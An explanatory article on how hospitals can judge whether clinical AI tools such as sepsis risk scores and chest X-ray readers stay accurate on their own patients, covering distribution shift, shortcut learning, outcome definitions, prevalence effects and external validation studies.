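# What hospitals should require of clinical AI before deployment: evidence that a tool stays accurate on their own patients

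## What is a hospital buying, and what does it mean for a clinical AI tool to be robust?

Clinical AI tools are software products that estimate a patient's risk of some event, read medical images or write clinical text. Hospitals get most of them from outside companies, and the accuracy figures in the sales material usually come from data the company chose. A tool can perform differently with the hospital's own patients, scanners and record-keeping, so the hospital has to decide what evidence to require before the tool affects anyone's care. The terms used to discuss that evidence come from statistics and machine learning, and some of them, especially "validation" and "robustness", mean different things to different people.

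An estimated 81% of US hospitals used some kind of AI, based on 2025 survey answers from 2,203 hospitals (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

### Risk scores, image readers and text writers

A risk score runs inside the electronic health record, the software that holds a hospital's patient charts. About 70% of US hospitals use AI to predict inpatients' risks. The usual example is a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which hours matter. The software combines vital signs, laboratory results and other chart entries into a number, recalculates it as new entries come in, and alerts a nurse or doctor when it crosses a threshold. At the University of California San Diego, the death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after one such tool went live, according to *Strategies for Embedding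 Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. That figure compares 705 days before the launch with 145 days after, so other changes in the hospital may explain part of the fall.

An image-reading device takes in a scan and returns a finding. English hospitals began installing such tools for chest X-rays and CT scans in 2024, under a national programme. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers that programme from the tenders onward. The software moves urgent scans up the reading list and highlights suspicious areas. Radiologists had to finish reading a scan themselves before they looked at the software's finding. In the US, 55% of hospitals use AI to help interpret images, and most of them get it from a source other than their records vendor.

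Language-model tools produce text. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of writing so that it can continue or answer the text it receives. Its most common hospital use is ambient documentation, in which software records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. Richwine and colleagues found ambient documentation in 73% of hospitals, more than any other use they asked about, and chatbots that answer patients' questions in 32%.

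In all these products, the tool includes the model, the alert threshold, and the point in the working day when someone acts on the output. Two hospitals that run the same sepsis model with different thresholds have different tools, with different error rates. Products also differ in how much they change after purchase. Nilsen, Hald and Neher (2026), in *When is AI “just another innovation”?*, contrast an image classifier whose internal settings stay locked with generative tools, whose output can vary between similar prompts. They note that even the locked classifier can lose accuracy if the hospital around it changes.

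### From request for proposals to go-live

A hospital often acquires a risk score without shopping for one, since the score may come as a feature of software the hospital already runs. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of US hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 used models from their electronic health record vendor. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written by a coalition of US hospitals, insurers and manufacturers, applies the same vetting to these embedded features as to separate purchases.

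Vetting starts before any vendor is involved. Under the guide, the hospital writes down the problem, asks whether something simpler than AI would solve it, and grades how much harm a failure could cause. Decision support that leaves the final decision to a clinician counts as medium impact. A system that drives triage counts as high impact, and a diagnostic system with no physician review counts as critical. The hospital has the information that matters at this stage: who its patients are, how common the condition is among them, which scanners it owns, and what its staff do when an alert goes off.

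The buyer then issues a request for proposals, or tender, and scores vendors' bids against minimum and desirable criteria. At this stage, the vendor is the one who knows which data went into the model, who the test patients were and where the tool failed. In *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation*, Evans, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) report from a workshop of British buyers and sellers that vendors withhold some of this information as commercially sensitive, and that buyers can interpret that explanation as evasion. National Health Service (NHS) purchasing rules require evidence of safety and effectiveness but not full disclosure of datasets or training methods, according to *When Innovation Leaves People Behind*.

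Besides secrecy, hospitals can struggle with the information they do receive. In the English chest programme, each regional network of hospitals received between four and nine bids. Several panel members told Ramsay and colleagues that the bids came with too much documentation, some of it too technical to use. Vendors had done little to tailor their bids to local conditions. Some panel members doubted that they could tell the bids apart.

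The programme expected contracts to be signed by November 2023, but the three networks that the researchers studied most closely signed between March and September 2024, after delays that included challenges from losing bidders. Once the contracts were signed, hospital IT staff, radiologists and the supplier connected the tool to local systems, tried it on past images and ran it in "shadow mode", in which the software processes live cases without influencing care. The buyers had therefore committed themselves before they had figures for their own patients. Producing those figures takes both parties, because the hospital has the images and diagnoses while the vendor has the software and knows its settings. Borycki, Peute and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System*, say that one known procurement error is failing to establish that an algorithm is valid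 at the buying site. A hospital can avoid this error by testing the tool before it signs, or by writing an acceptance test into the contract.

By June 2025 the tools were in clinical use at 43 of the programme's 66 hospital organisations. Once a tool is in use, the vendor and the hospital again know different things. The vendor knows when it changes the software, and the hospital learns what happened to its patients, often much later. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 82% of US hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated models for accuracy, and 71% said they evaluated all or most of their models.

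### Measuring accuracy on 1,000 patients

Developers fit a model to a training set and measure its performance on a held-out test set of cases not used in training. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a third set, the validation set, which developers use during training to avoid fitting the model too closely to the training examples. Clinicians usually use "validation" to mean a test on new patients, so a hospital needs to ask what a vendor means by "validated". Castro and colleagues also warn that when developers return to the same test set over many rounds, information from it leaks into the model and the reported score becomes unrealistic.

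Suppose a sepsis tool scores 1,000 inpatients, 100 of whom later develop sepsis. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the tool gives only four different scores.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Developed sepsis | Did not | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 33 | 17 | 66% |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 10% | 250 | 25 | 225 | 10% |
| 2% | 600 | 12 | 588 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

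The **threshold** is the score above which the tool raises an alert. At a threshold of 20%, it alerts on the 150 patients in the top two rows. **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert (63 of 100, or 63%). **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition who do not trigger one (813 of 900, or 90%). **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are correct (63 of 150, or 42%). Lowering the threshold to 5%, with no change to the model, raises sensitivity to 88%, but the tool then alerts on 400 patients and only 22% of the alerts are correct.

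**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the tool scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The patient with sepsis scores higher in 68,229 of them and ties in 15,342. If each tie counts as half, the AUROC is 75,900 / 90,000, or 0.84.

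**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. The tool is well calibrated in the lower three rows but overestimates risk in the top one, where it predicts 80% but 66% develop sepsis. AUROC cannot detect this kind of error. If a fault halved every score, the ranking of patients would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.84. But the 30% group would drop to 15%, below the alert threshold of 20%, and sensitivity would fall from 63% to 33%. A hospital that knows only a tool's AUROC therefore cannot tell how many alerts its nurses will get or how many cases the tool will miss.

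None of these measures applies directly to a drafted clinical note. A note has no score or threshold, and someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can count errors.

### What can change between the test and the ward

Write X for the information that goes into a tool and Y for the outcome it predicts or the finding it reports. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Distribution shift means that P(X, Y) in the hospital differs from P(X, Y) in the data behind the tool. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

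P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with a given outcome. Each factor can change, and so can the way a hospital records X or Y.

**The mix of inputs, P(X),** can differ between hospitals. A specialist heart centre admits sicker patients than a general hospital, so its blood markers of heart strain run higher. In the textbook version, called covariate shift, a patient with given readings still has the same risk as before. Castro and colleagues consider this case fairly benign because a well-fitted model carries over, provided that its training data covered the kinds of patients it is now used on. But *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* argues against assuming that the risk stays the same, because an unmeasured factor may affect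 both the inputs and the outcome. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, the source of the heart centre example, describes a scenario in which the tool's predictions rise there without a matching rise in actual events. If the old model was right and the same readings still carried the same risk, events would rise too.

**The rate of the outcome, P(Y).** At Phu Tho General Hospital, 27.9% of chest X-rays were abnormal, compared with 48.4% in the training data of the tool it was trying out. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that the tool's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. When disease is rarer, a smaller share of positive calls are correct, even if nothing else changes. But the X-ray equipment also differed, and the radiologists whose readings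 served as the standard may have used clinical information that the software lacked.

A new outcome rate also changes what a score means. If the tool moves from a hospital where 10% of inpatients develop sepsis to one where 5% do, and septic and non-septic patients look just as they did before, then by Bayes' rule the 30% predicted risk in the table corresponds to a risk of about 17%. The shift in P(Y) has also changed P(Y|X). Anyone who knows the new rate can correct for this shift by rescaling the predictions.

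**The link between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X),** can differ between hospitals. For example, one hospital may treat patients at the first sign of trouble while another waits. Among patients with the same heart rate and blood pressure, fewer then deteriorate at the quicker hospital, so a tool trained on data from the slower one overstates their risk. Hospitals can detect this problem only by comparing predictions with outcomes, because admission counts and average laboratory values would not reveal it.

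Hospitals can differ in how they record the image (X) or the outcome (Y). Castro and colleagues treat a scan as an imperfect measurement of the patient's real anatomy. A model built on images from a high-resolution research scanner may be used in a clinic with an older, weaker machine, where the images differ even if the patients do not. Two hospitals may also grade the same tumour on different scales, or one may have trainees label the cases while the other uses senior radiologists. The tool's apparent accuracy then changes because it is being judged against a different standard. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for these labelling differences other than reconciling the labels or relabelling the cases.

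### Robust to what?

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight different meanings of robustness across 274 publications. They included tolerance of noisy inputs, missing data, wrong labels in the training set, new populations and care settings, and deliberate attacks. Two vendors could both call a product robust in good faith, one because it still works on blurred images and the other because it worked in a second hospital. A buyer could learn nothing about either problem from a test of the other.

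A hospital can call a tool robust to a specific shift if a specified measure of its performance stays within a stated limit when that shift occurs. A common definition, that a model's predictions stay consistent under distribution shift, doesn't quite fit a hospital's needs. If the link between inputs and outcome changes, a tool can keep giving the same scores even though they are now wrong.

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose a similar structure in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. They recommend stating the mechanism that might degrade the tool and the performance measure to protect from it, then collecting the cases that matter for the task into a "robustness specification". Their example for a tool that drafts reports on MRI scans includes the four largest scanner manufacturers, common image artefacts, differences in contrast and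 resolution, and typing errors in the user's instructions.

For the sepsis tool, a claim of this kind might be that at a threshold of 20%, sensitivity stays above 60% and positive predictive value above 25% when the tool moves from the vendor's teaching hospitals to a community hospital with a sepsis rate between 5% and 10%. A hospital can test that claim by counting patients, but it can't test "our model is robust", because no result would contradict it.

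Developers often provide nothing this specific. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence, found for a third of the models, was similar performance across several datasets. They consider this weak evidence because usually nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% of the models had results on data from external sites.

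A specification covers only the shifts that somebody thought to name, and Xian and colleagues point out that several can affect a tool at once. At Phu Tho, both the rate of abnormal films and the equipment differed. Many of the abnormal films that the tool missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, which appeared in 0.46% of its training images.

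## Why can a tool that scores well on its test set do worse in a hospital?

A score on a held-out test set estimates how well a tool will do on more cases from the same source. If that source has the distribution P(X, Y), the average error of a model f on the test set approximates the expected error

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result as a contract about average performance on future data from P. If a hospital's patients, scanners and records also came from P, the contract would cover them. Usually they come from somewhere else, and then the test score gives no guarantee at all.

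The confidence interval beside a test score doesn't cover this risk either. It accounts only for chance in which cases from P ended up in the test set. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an X-ray model that had an AUROC of 0.931 (95% confidence interval 0.927 to 0.936) on held-out images, but 0.815 on images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The interval was narrow because the test set had 30,450 images, and adding more from the same hospitals would only have narrowed it further.

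### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that appears alongside a diagnosis in the training data but isn't part of the disease. Zech and colleagues looked for shortcuts in 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images as an outside test. The table gives each model's AUROC for pneumonia.

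| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the model trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the same images were tested one hospital at a time. The pooled score was higher because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%). If you pick one image with pneumonia and one without from the pooled set, the first probably comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

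A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. It detected the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping the corners would not have prevented this kind of identification, because in a sample of NIH images almost three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital.

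To find out whether the pneumonia models relied on this, the researchers drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut raised the AUROC to 0.899 on held-out images and lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

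The original pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, about as well as it did on Mount Sinai's images alone. Its internal score of 0.931 was misleading, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't show that the model got worse when it moved to Indiana. The 0.815 is itself uncertain (the interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate may also be partly due to labelling, because the software that read its reports counted even a mention of possible pneumonia as a positive.

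The risk remains even when a model is built for a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the visual differences only when they went through the images by hand.

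Some shortcuts would go undetected even in a test at another hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that has learned to detect tubes will score well wherever doctors use them, but it will miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and does not yet have a tube.

Researchers found the same fault in models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. Developers often took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such models did very well on held-out images and much worse on images from other hospitals. The models relied partly on text markers and the patient's position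 in the frame. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, found the same drop in performance on images from sources not used in training.

A tool can do worse on new data even within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from one institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on the set that had supplied the training images and 0.67 on the other, which extended almost a year further into the pandemic. Because both sets cover most of 2020, the passage of time may be only part of the reason.

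### What counts as sepsis, and when does it start?

A tool can also do worse in a hospital because the vendor and the hospital define the outcome differently. The most widely studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores inpatients' risk of sepsis. Epic Systems, which sells medical record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which calculates the score by adding up weighted chart entries.

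Epic's information sheet for its sepsis prediction tool reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the tool on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. The tool alerted on 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Such a model learns to predict the sepsis that doctors notice, at about the time they notice it. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the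 researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that did not matter clinically. He also argued that Epic's models deserve extra scrutiny because the company controls the platform they run on (Healthcare Innovation, 2021).

The timing of the scores matters as much as the definition. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) returned to Michigan's records and studied 77,582 hospitalisations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay, as an alert system in effect does, and changed only the point in the stay after which they ignored scores.

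| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Such orders appear in the chart, and a model that uses chart data can raise its score in response, which Kamran and colleagues call label leakage. The doctor then gets an alert for sepsis they already suspect. Before any sign of treatment, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

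There are reasons to treat the 0.47 with some caution. Counting only the scores before the first order leaves fewer from which to pick a patient's highest, while a patient who never needs treatment may contribute scores from a whole stay. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) points out that longer stays produce higher maximum scores by chance alone. A lactate order can also reflect a routine screen, and an alert might still help a doctor who has ordered a test but not yet decided on treatment.

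Epic objected on other grounds, with a spokesperson telling Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published good patient outcomes. That evidence is thin. In one before-and-after study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower once the alert was in use, but Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, know of no other study that shows better outcomes with the model. They warn that patients in the before-and-after study were selected by billing code, and that staff who are watching for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve.

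Other hospitals got different figures for the original model. Dutta and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.83 from a study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, and 0.77 from an emergency department that used Sepsis-3, a research definition that combines suspected infection with organ failure. Some of the variation comes from the patients, since those who are very sick can look septic when they are not. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

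### The revised Epic model

The findings above concern a model that Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees. It was trained on cases that met the Sepsis-3 definition, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases.

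| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, and this time the outside results roughly matched. Version 1 scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and version 2 performed better at every site and threshold.

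But the sites differ too much for one hospital to use another's threshold. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections patients have when they arrive than ones that develop in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

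One weakness of the study is that clinicians were receiving the tool's alerts. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as septic partly because someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates at the four sites did not change after launch, so the effect was probably small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem at Mass General Brigham, a system of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, by hiding the scores from clinicians. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was 0.89.

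They also tried two other definitions of sepsis on the same patients and scores. The AUROC was 0.85 with the CDC's surveillance definition and 0.94 with a version of the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality. The share of encounters that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. A vendor could therefore change its reported AUROC by 0.09 by choosing a different definition, without changing the model.

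Even studies that use the same named definition of sepsis can apply different criteria. Wong and colleagues took Sepsis-3 to require a two-point rise in a full organ-failure score, while Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used a shorter bedside score. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* infers infection from three days of antibiotics because the records at the Charité hospital in Berlin held no microbiology results. That study took a model trained on US intensive-care records, which had an AUROC of 0.84 on its test set, and applied it unchanged to 40,132 Berlin admissions, where its AUROC was 0.67. German patients and German practice may account for much of the fall, but the labels also differed slightly between the two datasets.

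Version 2 depends much less than version 1 on doctors having already suspected sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, counting only scores from before the first antibiotic or blood culture order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. That drop is hard to reconcile with Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis.

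An early warning also has to come before doctors would have acted without it. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read case histories based on eight real patients and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. For the cases that version 2 caught at Wong and colleagues' four sites, the typical warning came between 1.9 and 10.3 hours before the patient met those criteria. At the lower end of this range, many alerts would arrive after a doctor with the same information would have started treatment.

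The last choice is whether to judge the tool once per patient or once per score. Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues ran it silently at three hospitals near Boston, without local retraining, and got an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. When they tested, hour by hour, whether a high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24.

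Other teams that evaluated each of version 2's scores separately found a smaller drop. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 over an eight-hour window, and Wong and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.85 over twelve hours. Part of the difference may come from how AUROC was calculated. Most sepsis in the Boston study began within 12 hours of arrival, and an AUROC that compares patients only with others at the same hour of their stay gives a model no credit for predicting higher risk in those early hours. Evaluating each score separately is closer to the decision a nurse makes about whether to respond to an alert, since each alert takes time whether or not the patient becomes septic days later.

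### Rarer disease and different patients

A lower rate of disease reduces positive predictive value, and the effect can be large. Suppose a tool with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity is used on 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 2% |
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| True alerts (85% of them) | 170 | 17 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
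| False alerts (15% of them) | 120 | 147 |
| Positive predictive value | 170 / 290 = 59% | 17 / 164 = 10% |

The second hospital gets fewer alerts than the first, 164 compared with 290, but nine in ten of them are wrong. A positive predictive value from the first hospital is therefore almost useless to the second. Zech and colleagues' model from Mount Sinai is an extreme example. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each hospital, 48% of its positive calls were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH. Specificity also fell, from 43% to 18%, but most of the drop came from the lower prevalence of pneumonia at NIH. If specificity had stayed at 43%, still only about 2% of positive calls there would have been correct.

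Sensitivity and specificity vary with the mix of patients, although textbooks often treat them as fixed properties of a test. A hospital therefore can't rely on taking the vendor's figures and adjusting only for its own prevalence. Tuttle and colleagues report results by age for version 2 of the Epic model, all at a threshold of 25.

| Age | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
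|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% |
| All | 3.3% | 62% | 88% | 15% |

The positive predictive value is higher in the youngest group than in the oldest, even though it would be about 3% in the youngest and 27% in the oldest if the overall sensitivity and specificity applied at every age. Older patients tend to have more abnormal readings, whether or not they are septic, so more of them cross the threshold. A hospital with many elderly patients would get far more false alerts than one would expect from the vendor's averages.

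AUROC also depends on case mix. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and most were easy to tell apart from those who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts on its wards.

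Wards within one hospital also differ in this way. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compares nine hospital services and finds that 95% of clinical variables had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. Significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of the link, so the real difference may be smaller than it looks. The study's machine-learning models maintained their performance across services better than simple scores with fixed rules, presumably because they could rely on other variables instead.

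### Late blood counts and blurred photographs

Test sets tend to contain complete cases, but on a ward the information may arrive late or not at all. Version 2 of the Epic model can't give reliable scores in the first hour of a patient's visit unless a complete blood count is available, and Epic recommends ignoring the scores until then. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood. Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of septic patients at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

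The researchers' 60% sensitivity figure leaves out patients the tool could not have warned anyone about. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity falls to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. The gap between the hospitals has more to do with the laboratory and the speed of blood draws than with the model.

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had similar problems in Thailand. The software reads photographs of the back of the eye, and it had matched specialists in earlier tests. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use at 11 clinics where nurses took the photographs. The software did not grade images below a quality standard, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images.

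Many clinics had no room dark enough for a good photograph, and nurses had little time to retake failed ones. Patients whose images failed could be sent to a specialist elsewhere even when a nurse could see nothing wrong, and for some this meant a long journey. Slow internet connections also delayed results. None of these problems would lower the accuracy figure in a study that left out unusable photographs.

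Later results from Thailand were better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the country's national screening programme. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%, about as good as the retina specialists who checked the images. So the model had transferred well to Thai patients, and the earlier problems in the clinics came from the difficulty of getting a usable photograph and a quick answer.

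How a hospital displays alerts can hurt a tool's performance as much as a missing input can. Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first, to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the score-by-score AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance, even though the model's scores had not changed. Their explanation is that patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, and the silence then covers the hours when a warning would have been useful.

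### Models with the same test score

The causes described so far could in principle be found in the data or on the ward, but D'Amour and colleagues describe one that lies in training itself. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the held-out test set. These models may behave differently on other data, and the test score doesn't help the developer choose among them.

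Suppose that in a set of training and test images, every pneumonia patient has a visible cloudy patch in the lung and a portable scanner's lettering in the corner, while healthy patients have neither. A model could learn to use either the patch or the lettering and get a perfect test score. At a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, a model that uses the patch would still work, but one that uses the lettering would label every patient as having pneumonia. The model the developer gets may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

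Underspecification differs from an ordinary shortcut, where the misleading feature improves the test score and training favours it every time. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. The ink carried information that the rest of the photograph lacked, so any model that did as well as possible on the test set had to use it. With underspecification, a good model can score just as well on the test set as a flawed one, but nothing in the training process selects for it.

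D'Amour and colleagues tested how often this happens by training groups of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting numbers. Models in the same group scored about the same on held-out data, but their scores varied more on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular weakness. The researchers found this pattern in every application they tried, including medical imaging and risk prediction from health records.

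A test result applies only to the version of the model that produced it. If a vendor retrains its model and gets the same test score, the new version may still behave differently on a hospital's own patients. This also applies to local retraining. Each health system that retrains version 2 of the Epic model ends up with its own model, so Emory's results came from a model that Michigan doesn't have.

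Local retraining may well help, and Dutta and colleagues think it could explain why version 2 stayed accurate at their hospitals. The published studies can't show how much it adds. All four systems in Wong and colleagues' study had retrained the model, so there was no standard version to compare. Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version and got an AUROC of 0.86 per patient, in the middle of the range for the retrained versions, though they identified sepsis differently. Measuring the effect of retraining would require running both versions on the same patients.

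### How often does performance fall, and by how much?

The best count of how often algorithms do worse on outside data comes from *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), which covers 86 algorithms. Performance fell for 81% of them. It fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 49%, and by at least 0.10 for 24%. Some decline is therefore normal, but about half the algorithms lost little or nothing.

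These figures cover only algorithms that researchers tested elsewhere and reported on, so we can't know how the rest would do. They also use the internal score as the baseline, and the pneumonia study showed that this score can be too high. A tool's score can therefore fall even if the tool does no worse at the new hospital than it did at the old one.

In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) reviewed 275 publications from 2017 to April 2026 and found that external validation (testing on outside data) and prospective testing (following patients forward in time) were both uncommon. Only 13 measured effects on workflow, and 20 reported results for subgroups of patients. The review probably exaggerates the shortage of external validation because of how it selected publications. To narrow a very large search, the reviewers kept publications that showed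 signs of prospective testing, implementation, economic analysis or a review of other studies, and set aside those whose main merit was external validation or data from several sites.

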